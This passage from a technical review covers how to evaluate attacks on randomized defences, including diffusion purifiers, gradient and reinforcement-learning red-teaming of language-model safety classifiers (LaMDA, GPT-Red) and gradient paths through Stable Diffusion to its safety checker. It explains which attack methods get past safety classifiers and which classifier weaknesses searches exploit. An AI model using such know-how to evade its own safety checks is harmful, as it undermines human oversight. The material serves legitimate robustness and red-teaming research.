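| 128 | 0.4 | 99% | 98% |

An attack can make progress with few runs per step, but it then needs more steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of runs and steps with exact gradients in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. With 20 PGD steps, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.04% with one run per step and 55.96% with ten. With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, it fell to 48.93%. An attack of that size on 1,024 ImageNet pictures took about seven days on eight GPUs, or 1.3 GPU hours per picture.

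Averaging removes random error but not systematic error. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, averaged gradients over 20 runs per step in two attacks on DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 80.39% under the attack that used BPDA and 43.53% under the one that used exact gradients. More runs would only have brought the BPDA attack's estimate closer to the average of the wrong gradients.

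### Three ways to score a random defence

After an attack produces its final picture, the tester has to decide what counts as a failure. In single-run scoring, the tester purifies the picture once and checks the label. In any-of-N scoring, the tester purifies it N times and counts a failure if any label is wrong. In majority voting, the tester also purifies it N times, but takes the most common label as the system's answer.

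If each run has a 10% chance of error, the chance that ten runs are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one error is about 65%. The chance that six or more are wrong is about 0.01%.

| Chance of error per run | At least one of ten wrong | Six or more of ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 17% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% |

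Majority voting helps the defender when most runs are right and the attacker when most are wrong. Du and colleagues found both effects when they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 runs, which works much like a vote. Against an attack that limited the change to each pixel, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 43.53% for a single run to 41.76%. Against a weaker attack that limited the total size of the change, it rose from 70.00% to 77.65%.

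A single run per picture can't show whether errors are concentrated on certain pictures or spread across all of them. A system that always fails on 10% of pictures and a system that fails 10% of the time on every picture both score 90% on a single run. Under any-of-ten scoring, which counts a picture as wrong if any of ten runs fails, the first still scores 90% but the second scores 35%. Diffusion purifiers have errors of both kinds. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that 46.3% of their attacked pictures fooled DiffPure on some runs and not on others. Without an attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 90.98% per run, but it labelled only 76.56% of pictures correctly in all ten runs. That lower figure is the right baseline for any-of-ten results under attack.

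The appropriate score depends on what the attacker can do. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider someone who submits the same picture repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A defence with fixed noise would give the same answer every time, but one with fresh noise gives the attacker another chance with each attempt. A login system might block an account after ten failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter with no record of past attempts sets no such limit. In their conference slides, they say that any-of-N scoring understates robustness, but it is the right measure for a system that allows N attempts.

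The tester can also give an attack too many chances by accident. Suppose an attack purifies its current picture once per step and stops as soon as the label is wrong. A picture with a 5% chance of being misclassified on each run has a 99.4% chance of being misclassified at least once in 100 steps, even if the attack never improves it. Du and colleagues warn against counting that first error as a successful attack. They applied their own scoring to DiffAttack's saved pictures, averaging over 50 new runs, and measured 61.57% robust accuracy for DiffPure, compared with the published figure of 46.88%.

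Picking the best step afterwards has a similar effect. In the attack on a nine-step purifier in *Keep It Real*, accuracy at one step of the search was 21.9%, about six points below the average for the second half. With only 64 pictures, some of that difference is probably luck. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* avoids the problem by scoring finished pictures with fresh noise, but its attack averages two runs per step, which reduces the random error by only 29%.

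More scoring runs also make results easier to reproduce. In three trials by Du and colleagues on the same 60 pictures, the standard deviation of DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 5.36 points with one scoring run per picture to 1.67 points with 50.

The same problem may affect the exact-gradient results of Kassis and colleagues for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, which were 17.19% under any-of-ten scoring and 39.45% under majority vote. Their attack checked for success as it ran and stopped once it succeeded, so both figures may partly reflect lucky draws. A picture that is misclassified on 40% of runs will be misclassified by a ten-run majority vote about one time in six, so an attack that repeats the vote at every step will probably succeed by chance eventually.

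### When runs disagree

EOT finds the direction that raises the average loss across runs. Wang and colleagues argue that this can be the wrong direction, because some runs are vulnerable to a shared input change while others resist it or need a different one. The gradients of these other runs then cancel or outweigh those of the vulnerable runs. Wang and colleagues call this problem the gradient dilemma.

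Suppose that raising a certain pixel far enough would fool six runs out of ten, and lowering it would fool the other four. At the starting picture, the loss rises with a slope of 1 in the six runs and falls with a slope of 2 in the four. The average slope is

$$0.6\cdot 1 - 0.4\cdot 2 = -0.2,$$

so PGD lowers the pixel and fools four runs at most, although raising it would have fooled six. Wang and colleagues prove a more general version for two groups of runs. If the loss of each group has a single peak and the two peaks are far enough apart, an attack on the average does worse than one that targets just one of the groups. The losses of real networks can have many peaks, so the theorem shows how averaging can fail but not how often it does.

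The DiffHammer attack estimates how likely each run is to belong to the largest group of runs that a single change could fool, and weights that run's gradient accordingly. It combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates the result through one representative run. This was about ten times faster than using every run's full gradient, and raised DiffPure's any-of-ten accuracy by only 1.17 points.

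In the original tests, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's any-of-ten accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 31.05% for PGD with ordinary averaging. For GDMP, the figures were 27.54% and 36.91%. DiffHammer's advantage almost disappeared when the classifier behind the purifier had been trained on adversarial images. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy by itself but 52% to 54% per run behind DiffPure, so the purifier made it less robust even before counting repeated attempts. Under any-of-ten scoring, its accuracy behind DiffPure was 35% to 36%. These ranges cover the four attacks that Wang and colleagues used.

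Kassis and colleagues reject a fixed division between vulnerable and resistant runs. They argue from their theorem that an attack with correct gradients can steer resistant runs towards errors as well. They used their corrected gradients to rerun DiffHammer and a plain attack that weights all runs equally.

| Purifier | Scoring | Plain attack | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Any of ten | 17.19% | 10.16% |
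| DiffPure | Majority vote | 39.45% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Any of ten | 7.03% | 7.81% |
| GDMP | Majority vote | 16.8% | 25.39% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's weighting brings no benefit and can do harm. The majority-vote results support this conclusion, since DiffHammer leads by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure and trails by 22 on GDMP. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences under any-of-ten scoring to chance, but the gap on DiffPure is 18 images, more than twice the expected sampling error. DiffHammer may increase the attack's success on some runs at the expense of others, which can help when one failure is enough and hurt when most runs have to fail. Results for two purifiers on one set of images can't establish this.

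Correct gradients don't rule out the dilemma in principle either, since all the slopes in the pixel example are exact and their average still points towards the smaller group. But correcting the gradients seems to have mattered more than the weighting. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the plain attacks left DiffPure at 31% to 34% under any-of-ten scoring, and the corrected attack left it at 17.19%. That drop is larger than the 8.4 points by which DiffHammer originally beat PGD.

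### Changes that survive the noise

Ordinary PGD treats every pixel separately, and its changes often look like fine grain. A diffusion purifier adds independent noise to each pixel, which easily masks such changes. A change shared by a whole patch is harder to mask because averaging shrinks independent noise by the square root of the number of values averaged, which is also why EOT works. Averaging over a 10-by-10-pixel patch shrinks the noise to a tenth of its size but leaves a uniform brightness shift unchanged.

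Kassis and colleagues built a low-frequency attack on this principle, adapting an earlier method for removing watermarks. The attack passes the altered picture through a series of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and uses the gradient to adjust both the picture and the filters. Under majority vote, it reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% across two purifiers, two sets of images and several classifiers. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 2.73% or 3.13%, depending on the classifier. With a classifier trained on adversarial images, it was 0.78%.

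This attack limited the change to the whole picture, as measured by LPIPS, and set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. LPIPS compares two pictures by how a neural network responds to them, and roughly tracks how different they look to people. Kassis and colleagues took their threshold of 0.05 from earlier work that found such changes hard to see. A smooth shift can stay under that threshold and still change individual pixels by more than 8/255, so the fall from 39.45% to 3.13% doesn't measure the effect of low frequencies alone. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency attack also averaged 128 runs per step, compared with ten for the attack it replaced. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same number of runs and the same limit.

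The result still matters for anyone who relies on a purifier, because an attacker has no reason to stay within a per-pixel limit. Researchers use that limit since it is easy to define and compare.

### Does randomness protect the classifier?

An attacker who knew the next run's random numbers could treat the purifier as an ordinary fixed function. Let F_r(δ) be 1 if the system mislabels x + δ in run r, and 0 otherwise. Then

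$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[F_r(\delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max_{\delta} F_r(\delta)\big].$$

The left side is the best success rate of an attacker who must choose the change before the noise is drawn. The right side is the best success rate of an attacker who sees the noise first. Suppose two sets of noise are equally likely, and raising a pixel fools the classifier only under the first, while lowering it does so only under the second. An attacker who sees the noise always succeeds, while one who must guess succeeds half the time. A better gradient can't close that gap, so the noise does protect the classifier, at least against a single attempt.

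EOT may also fall short of the left side because it averages too few runs or stops at a local maximum. Only this shortfall counts as gradient masking, and it makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the attacker gains from knowing the noise. Their purifier, which is similar to DiffPure but smaller, adds noise to the input and again at every denoising step.

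| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise | 45.41% |
| Noise in the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| All | 16.80% |

They conclude that the purifier's robustness comes mainly from randomness, and that it can be weak at removing adversarial changes. Liu and Wei found a similar drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 71.9% against PGD with one run per step to 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking.

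The two teams interpret the drop differently. To check whether a single change could work for all noise, Liu and colleagues let an attacker see 128 sets of noise and follow the average gradient over them. The loss rose much less than when the attacker targeted one known set, which they take as evidence that randomness gives real protection. Their test used a single gradient step, so a longer search might have found a change that works better across all the sets. Liu and Wei point out that EOT's changes have a correlation of only 0.17 with those of an attacker who knows the noise. The low correlation shows that EOT misses the best change for a particular run, but an attacker who can't predict the noise couldn't have found that change either.

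With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, the attack lowered the robust accuracy of Liu and colleagues' purifier from 47.27% to 41.02%, so at least six points of the original figure came from a weak attack. The purifier's true single-run robustness to an attacker who can't foresee the noise is therefore at most about 41%. By the inequality, it should be no lower than the accuracy against an attacker who knows everything, roughly 17%, although a stronger attack might lower that figure too. It is unknown how much of the gap between 17% and 41% is real protection and how much is measurement error.

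The robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise has a simpler explanation. Liu and Wei found that, with fixed noise, DiffPure-style purification shrank the differences between nearby inputs to about a quarter of their original size. Versions that shrank them more were also more robust. One that reduced differences to 55% of their original size kept 0.1% accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise, while one that reduced them to 30% kept 8.6%.

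Lucas and colleagues had earlier argued that randomness contributes little to robustness. In their tests, DiffPure had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with a fixed seed, and alternating between three seeds worked as well as fresh noise. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising. But later attacks with exact gradients brought DiffPure with fresh noise below 50%, so the 88%, and probably the 67%, are too high because the attack was weak. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component. If their fixed seed didn't cover the noise in the denoising steps, their test resembled the second row of the table above, where knowing the noise made little difference.

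Their warning about repeated attempts doesn't depend on those figures. Fixing the seed removes the benefit of resubmitting a picture, but it exposes the system to an attacker who learns the seed. Majority voting uses new noise for each run and makes occasional errors much rarer, but it requires purifying every input several times.

Liu and colleagues suggest using randomness more deliberately by increasing the variance of the gradients, while also training the diffusion model on adversarial changes. That training raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11%. It also helped when the attacker knew the noise, so the gain didn't come from randomness alone. Kassis and colleagues give the same 62.11% as the earlier result for plain DiffPure. If they took it from the retrained version, their corrected single-run attack improved on the earlier one by about 8 points instead of 14.

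*DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that makes gradients from different random runs point in different directions, so that averaging them gives no consistent attack direction. The paper reports better results than other random defences against PGD with EOT, BPDA and transferred attacks, and argues that the defence avoids false robustness because it stays fully differentiable. But stochastic gradients can mask weaknesses in a differentiable system too. Raising the number of runs per step would help to distinguish real robustness from noise that hides weaknesses. If robust accuracy keeps falling as runs are added, the attack was using too few samples. For Liu and colleagues' purifier, the decline slowed as they added runs, which suggests that sampling error explains only part of its resistance to EOT.

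## Language models followed by a text classifier

A language model writes a reply by choosing tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed list. Its output therefore does not change smoothly as its input changes, unlike the output of a diffusion purifier whose noise is held constant.

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "cat" if the number is below 0.5, "dog" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "fox" if it is higher. If the number is 0.62, the token is "dog". If a change to the prompt then raises the probability of "cat" to 0.51, the token is still "dog" and the classifier receives the same text. The derivative of the classifier's score is zero until the probability of "cat" reaches 0.62, where the token switches to "cat" and the score jumps.

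Averaging over many random numbers doesn't fix this, because the gradient is zero in every run, as it is for a purifier that chooses between two stored pictures. Prompts also consist of tokens, so a search has the same problem at the input, where it can't change a word by a small amount.

### Each token affects the next

A language model selects each token based on the prompt and all the earlier tokens in its reply. The prompt can therefore affect the fourth token directly or through any combination of the first three, which makes eight routes. For the fifteenth token, there are 16,384 routes. A gradient has to pass through the selection of every token on its route.

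The direct route passes through only one choice, however long the reply is. A longer reply need not shrink the gradient, because the input enters again at every step, as it does in Defense-GAN's long search. A bigger difficulty is that one early choice can redirect everything after it. El Harzli and Cao (2026), in *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming*, have a model pick a long series of yes-or-no values in order, and note that switching an early value can flip many later ones in a single step. That helps their search, which benefits from jumping between distant solutions. But a gradient through a language model is computed for the reply the model has just written, and a small step along it may produce a quite different reply.

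### Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a smooth substitute for drawing a token. It starts from an exact way of drawing one: take the logarithm of each token's probability πᵢ, add a random number gᵢ from a distribution called the Gumbel, and pick the token with the largest total. This picks every token exactly as often as its probability requires. Gumbel-softmax uses the same totals but turns them into weights that add up to 1:

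$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

The model's next step takes as input a blend of tokens in these proportions. A low temperature τ puts almost all the weight on the winning token, and a high one spreads it more evenly over the list.

In the example, the random numbers for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 0.2, 1.7 and 0.1. The totals are −0.49, 0.50 and −1.51, so "dog" has the highest total by a clear margin. In a second draw, the number for "dog" is only 0.7, which makes its total −0.50, almost a tie with "cat". The table gives the weights at two temperatures and the slope, which is how fast the weight of "dog" rises with its log-probability before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

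| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear win: weights of cat, dog, fox | 0.25, 0.66, 0.09 | 0.00005, 0.99995, almost 0 |
| Clear win: slope | 0.22 | 0.0005 |
| Near tie: weights of cat, dog, fox | 0.43, 0.42, 0.15 | 0.53, 0.47, 0.00002 |
| Near tie: slope | 0.24 | 2.5 |

At temperature 1, the slope is nearly the same in both draws, but the first draw's "dog" is one-third cat and fox. At 0.1, the first draw is almost entirely "dog" and has almost no gradient, while the second has a slope about 5,000 times as steep. Most draws at low temperatures resemble the first, so the useful signal comes from rare, very large gradients. El Harzli and Cao proved that the gradient's variance grows in proportion to 1/τ as the temperature τ falls. By their formula, the slope for two equally likely tokens at a temperature of 0.01 averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 2.

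High temperatures cause a different error, because the classifier's training did not include blends. Let w be the weight of "dog" in the blend, and suppose a classifier should give 1 for "dog" and 0 for anything else. The formulas w and 2w² − w both do this on real tokens, where w is 0 or 1. At w = 0.2, though, their slopes are 1 and −0.2, so a search using the second formula would reduce the weight of "dog" to raise the score. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models to reason in blended tokens, treats blends that fall outside the model's vocabulary as a risk and uses Gumbel-softmax to keep them close to real tokens.

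These errors can build up over a long output. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) compared Gumbel-softmax gradients with exact ones in a simulation that makes random choices at each time step. At a temperature of 1, the estimates varied little, but their average moved further from the true gradient as the simulation went on. At 0.1, the average stayed close to the true gradient, but individual estimates varied more. A tester who chose the temperature with the more consistent estimates would therefore have chosen the more biased gradient.

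Jang and colleagues suggest starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually, but *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) reports that gradients diverged when the temperature fell too far, and sometimes even when it didn't. The paper also conjectures that the bias can outweigh the signal when the objective responds only weakly to the choices, which would matter for a safety classifier that is already confident.

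A common variant, called straight-through, passes a single token forward, so the classifier reads ordinary text, and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. The gradient is therefore still approximate, much like the one BPDA computes using a stand-in for a purifier.

### Gradient-Based Red Teaming

The clearest published test of a full generator-classifier pipeline is still the 2024 test by Wichers and colleagues at Google. The generator was a frozen 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google chat model. The same network also served as the safety classifier. After the reply, the software fed it a special marker and used the probability that its next token would be the "safe" label as the loss, without taking the logarithm.

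The prompt had six adjustable tokens. For each position, the search kept a probability for every token in the vocabulary, all equal at first, and used Gumbel-softmax to turn these probabilities into a blended prompt. The model then generated four tokens, with Gumbel-softmax at every step, and the gradient ran from the safety score back through the reply to the prompt probabilities. At the end, the researchers kept only the most likely token at each position. For each version that adjusted the prompt directly, they did 200 runs from different random starts.

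For the final test, the model generated 15 tokens instead of four, always choosing the most likely next token. A separate LaMDA classifier with 8 billion parameters scored the replies, and only those with an unsafe score above 0.9 counted as unsafe. The table gives the number of unique successful prompts as a share of all 200 prompts.

| Method | Separate classifier, reply only | Separate classifier, prompt and reply | Training classifier, prompt and reply |
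|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| With realism term | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Response-only | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned prompt writer | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Prompts written by people | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The realism term penalises prompts that an ordinary language model finds unlikely. In the response-only version, the training classifier received the reply with a fixed greeting in place of the prompt. The fine-tuned writer is a language model trained using the gradient to produce prompts. The human-written prompts come from a public collection of attempts to provoke chatbots.

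Gradients evidently can pass through several token choices and still guide a search, since the response-only version had no other route to the prompt. Its score also rose with length, from 0.57 with five prompt tokens and three reply tokens to 0.77 with eight and six, and 0.85 with nine and six. These results don't isolate the effect of reply length, because longer prompts give the search more tokens to change and the researchers tuned the settings for each length. But there was no sign of the gradient fading over six tokens. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and nobody can extrapolate that far from these figures.

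### What the search exploited

The basic version succeeded against its training classifier in 71% of runs, but only 12% of its prompts led to replies that the separate classifier, which was not given the prompt, labeled unsafe. Abuse in the prompt could trigger the training classifier regardless of the model's reply. Some of the apparent successes were fragments of web-page code.

This route from the prompt straight to the classifier skips every token choice in the reply, so its gradient is much cleaner. The published settings suggest that the search relied on it. In the basic version, the temperature for the reply started at 12 and rose to 40. Even at 12, a token whose log-probability leads another's by 10 gets only about 2.3 times as much weight, before noise is added. For roughly the first third of the search, the classifier therefore received a nearly even blend of the whole vocabulary,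 which contained little information about what the model would generate. In the response-only version, where the gradient had to pass through the reply, the temperature fell to 0.145 and the classifier received whole tokens throughout.

Having the classifier score only the response removed that shortcut but left others. Many of the prompts and replies were in German, although LaMDA's training text was mainly English. Wichers and colleagues think the classifier may have wrongly flagged harmless German. For the fine-tuned writer, translating the replies into English before scoring them cut the success rate from 0.24 to 0.19. The classifier also labeled opinions about political parties as unsafe, and the response-only search found prompts full of political names.

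The realism term raised success on the separate classifier, judging the reply alone, about fivefold, from 0.12 to 0.62. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to greater variety, since repeated prompts count only once. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because fewer repeats should have raised every column by a similar factor, and success on the training classifier rose by only a third. Favoring prompts closer to ordinary language may also have kept the search away from odd strings that only the training classifier misjudged. The prompts were still far from natural. Two of the researchers rated them 2.29 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 1.73 for the basic version and 5.00 for reinforcement learning.

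### A safer model

The researchers then attacked a LaMDA model that they had trained on human safety ratings to prefer safe replies. They tested only the basic and response-only versions of their attack, alongside reinforcement learning and the human prompts.

| Method | Original model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Response-only | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.12 | 0.00 |
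| Prompts written by people | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The separate classifier produced all these figures by reading only the reply. If the safer model gave most short prompts much the same harmless answer, and the training classifier's score for that answer was saturated, the objective would have been flat, which would explain the response-only result. The basic version, which kept working, would still have had a usable gradient because its classifier read the prompt directly.

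The published samples fit this only in part. Of ten randomly chosen response-only prompts on the safer model, three led to replies with unsafe scores of 0.03 or less, as would be expected if the search had stalled. Five led to scores between 0.36 and 0.78, so those searches probably made some progress but ended short of the 0.9 threshold. The scores come from the separate classifier, which also saw the prompt, so they are only a rough guide to the loss that the search was optimizing.

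The safety training may also have worked, leaving few six-token prompts that could draw an unsafe reply. Reinforcement learning and human prompts, which need no gradient through the reply, found almost nothing too. Another possible explanation is the settings, since the paper lists none specific to the safer model, and a temperature that works well for one model may work badly for another.

The basic version's 0.20 is weaker evidence than it looks that the safer model is still dangerous. That model sometimes repeated or completed a bracket symbol that antisemites use to mark Jewish names. Wichers and colleagues counted these replies as unsafe under their own rule because the separate classifier did not flag them. In some samples, the model had only closed brackets that the prompt had opened. In a random sample of ten, two replies scored above 0.9, and both contained the symbol. One group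 of settings for the basic method produced the symbol in about half of all prompts, while another never did, so the rise from 0.12 to 0.20 may reflect the change of settings more than the change of model.

An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations by letting the classifier read the prompt but blocking the gradient along that direct route, so that only the reply could guide the search. Wichers and colleagues mention this version but did not try it. If it failed on the safer model while the basic version still succeeded, the difference would have to come from the direct route.

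After training on 224 of the most successful discovered prompts, the basic version's success rate fell from 0.12 to 0.02 and the response-only version's from 0.57 to 0.10. Here too, a lower rate could mean that the model has fewer failures or that the search no longer reaches them, though the response-only search still succeeds one time in ten, so it has clearly not lost its gradient altogether.

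### Learning from the score alone

Reinforcement learning avoids the break by never differentiating the choice of token. Its simplest form, REINFORCE, uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big],$$

where y is a sampled text, R(y) its score and θ whatever the search adjusts. The probability of a text is smooth even though the text is not. In red teaming, θ usually stands for the weights of an attacking language model and y for the prompt it writes. The target model and the classifier only have to return a score, so the attacker needs no access to their weights.

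In the three-token example, let the score be 1 for "dog" and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the log-probability of "dog" before rescaling. The true gradient is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. REINFORCE returns 0.7 when the model draws "dog", which happens 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its estimates average exactly 0.21 but vary from draw to draw. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* describes REINFORCE as right on average but noisy, and relaxations such as Gumbel-softmax as biased. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) described the same choice for text generators that learn from a classifier.

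This method also fails when unsafe replies are rare. If one sampled prompt in 10,000 leads to an unsafe reply and everything else scores zero, the other 9,999 samples contribute nothing. Graded classifier scores help only if differences among the scores of harmless replies indicate how close those replies are to being harmful. Reinforcement learning's result of zero on the safer LaMDA may be due to training stalling because too few samples had useful scores.

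On the original model, reinforcement learning scored 0.12, compared with 0.57 and 0.62 for the better gradient methods, partly because its prompts were repetitive. In a random sample of ten of its prompts, seven led to replies that scored above 0.9 with the prompt in view. The prompts usually worked, but they were so alike that only 22 of 200 counted as unique successes, and doubling the number of prompts to 400 added just two more. The gradient methods also had more tuning, with 500 to 1,000 trials each, while the sweep for reinforcement learning covered five training temperatures and four regularisation strengths. In this test, the gradient methods were better at finding many different failures in a model whose weights are available, but reinforcement learning was much better at writing prompts that a person might plausibly type.

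Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, compared the two approaches for training a 4-billion-parameter model to write positive film reviews. The gradient changes the generator's weights instead of its prompt, but it still has to pass through the same token choices. The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax reached an average score of 0.763 on new prompts, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, a widely used refinement of reinforcement learning. By the paper's measure, gradient variance was 0.003 for straight-through and 0.050 for REINFORCE.

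The version that passed blends forwards scored 0.590, worse than REINFORCE, and its gradient variance was 68.44, more than a thousand times REINFORCE's. This appears to conflict with a proposition in the same paper that Gumbel-softmax gradients vary no more than REINFORCE's "under mild regularity conditions". Evidently, either the conditions did not hold or the proof sketch leaves something out. The scores also come from the kind of reward model that the gradient was optimising against, so a high score could mean better reviews or text that exploits the reward model. A separate classifier revealed this distinction for LaMDA.

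Nel had to give the reward model the same vocabulary as the generator, because a blend of the generator's tokens is not a meaningful input for a classifier that tokenizes text differently. LaMDA met this condition automatically because the same model was both generator and classifier. A safety classifier from another model family usually would not meet it, and an attacker would then need a further approximation to connect the generator to the classifier, even with access to all the weights.

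*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses the gradient of the score only to propose changes to a sampled text. It then computes the exact score of each changed text and uses those scores for training. A bad gradient therefore wastes proposals but doesn't distort the scores used for training.

### Red teaming since 2024

Red teaming has largely moved towards scoring whole replies and learning from the score. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, December 2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons for this change. Success on a language model is usually not differentiable, and gradient searches tend to produce text that no user would send. They instead trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and gave it a separate goal for each attempt. For unsafe content, they scored the attacker by averaging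 a language model's judgement of whether the reply met the goal with the verdict of OpenAI's moderation classifier. They also rewarded the attacker for differing from its earlier attempts, which addressed the repetition that had limited reinforcement learning on LaMDA.

Prompt searches that use the target's weights can also optimize for the whole reply. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that maximizing the expected harmfulness of full replies exposed many more failures than trying to elicit a fixed opening phrase, so older fixed-phrase tests had overstated robustness.

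Scoring has also become more elaborate. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together, using separate verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, allows the judge to be a reasoning model that explains its verdict. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a judge rates each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the attacker's goal, for harm and for detail, and the score is relevance multiplied by the sum of the other two. A reply with zero relevance therefore scores zero, however harmful or detailed it is. This blocks the kind of shortcut that the basic search found on LaMDA, but it also creates a plateau, since all such replies get the same score.

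Judges still make errors that a search can exploit. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a score of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is enough to draw an attacker towards meaningless text when most sensible prompts score lower. Its method discards any prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference language model. This filter serves the same purpose as the realism term of 2024, but it is a cut-off and needs no gradient. The method also ignores small differences in score, which may come from chance. The attacker is designed to produce prompts in proportion to their scores instead of repeating the best one, and it found 134 distinct successful prompts, compared with 17 for an earlier method of the same type.

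OpenAI has applied this approach at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for that stage of training its main models. The attacker's score depends on what the target finally does, and an attempt that breaks the rules of the test earns zero. For tests of refusals, the researchers also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have and requests that already contain the harmful material. The attacker outperformed human red-teamers on one set of scenarios, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks to make that model more resistant.

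Wallace and colleagues regard gradient-guided searches as complementary, but note that these searches often need the target's weights and many queries, and that their results transfer poorly to other models. Attacks that don't use gradients can still stall, however. On ten internal tests of whether an agent would leak data, an untrained GPT-5.5 attacker did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier cases and then stopped making progress. GPT-Red also succeeded on harder cases against the same target with the same tools.

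## Image generators followed by a safety checker

A text-to-image generator also takes words as input, but it turns them into numbers at the start, and every later step up to the safety score is a smooth calculation. The gradient of the score can therefore pass back through the whole generator and stops only at the words.

### From the prompt to the released image

Most published tests use Stable Diffusion, an open family of image generators. Its software splits the prompt into tokens, and a text encoder turns these into a prompt embedding. In version 1.4 the embedding is a grid of 77 by 768 numbers, according to *SafeGuider* (2025). The generator starts with a latent, a compressed form of the picture, filled with random noise. A network removes the noise step by step, taking in the embedding at every step, and a decoder then expands the latent into pixels. A safety checker scores the finished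 picture, and the product returns a black image if the score crosses a threshold.

| Link | Usable derivative? |
|---|---|
| Words to tokens | No, because a token can't change by a small amount |
| Tokens' vectors to prompt embedding | Yes |
| Embedding and noise to finished latent | Yes, if the noise is held fixed |
| Latent to picture | Yes |
| Picture to checker's score | Yes |
| Score to verdict | No, it is zero except at the threshold |
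| Verdict to released image | No, every blocked picture becomes the same black one |

An attacker with the weights of both models can use gradients between the embedding and the score, because that part of the pipeline is differentiable. The clearest evidence that gradients remain usable across it comes from research on making images safer.

### Adjusting the embedding and the noise

Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, generate a picture in 50 denoising steps and score it with Q16, an open image-safety classifier. They send the gradient back through all 50 steps, adjust both the embedding and the noise, and generate the picture again. The model's weights stay fixed. The search minimises

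$$5 - 5p + \lambda R,$$

where p is Q16's probability that the picture is safe. R penalises noise that no longer resembles random draws from a normal distribution, because the generator makes poor pictures from such noise. The search starts from the best of five random draws and stops when p passes 0.5, or after 25 rounds.

This objective uses the plain probability, which is nearly flat when Q16 is confident that a picture is unsafe. The optimiser, a variant of Adam, rescales small gradients, which may be why so few searches stalled. The table gives results for 331 prompts that a public collection lists as producing inappropriate images more than 90% of the time. The match score measures how well the picture fits the original prompt.

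| What the search changes | Unsafe according to Q16 | Match with prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, best of ten pictures | 43% | 27.26 | none |
| Noise only | 20% | 26.66 | 27.7 |
| Embedding only | 3% | 20.78 | 13.1 |
| Both | 1% | 23.89 | 6.6 |

The 27.7 rounds exceed the stated limit of 25, so this comparison must have used a different limit or way of counting. Peng and colleagues argue that the embedding determines what a picture shows and the noise mostly determines its details, so the gradient for the noise is small when the prompt itself is a request for something harmful. The slow progress with noise alone fits this, though they report no gradient sizes.

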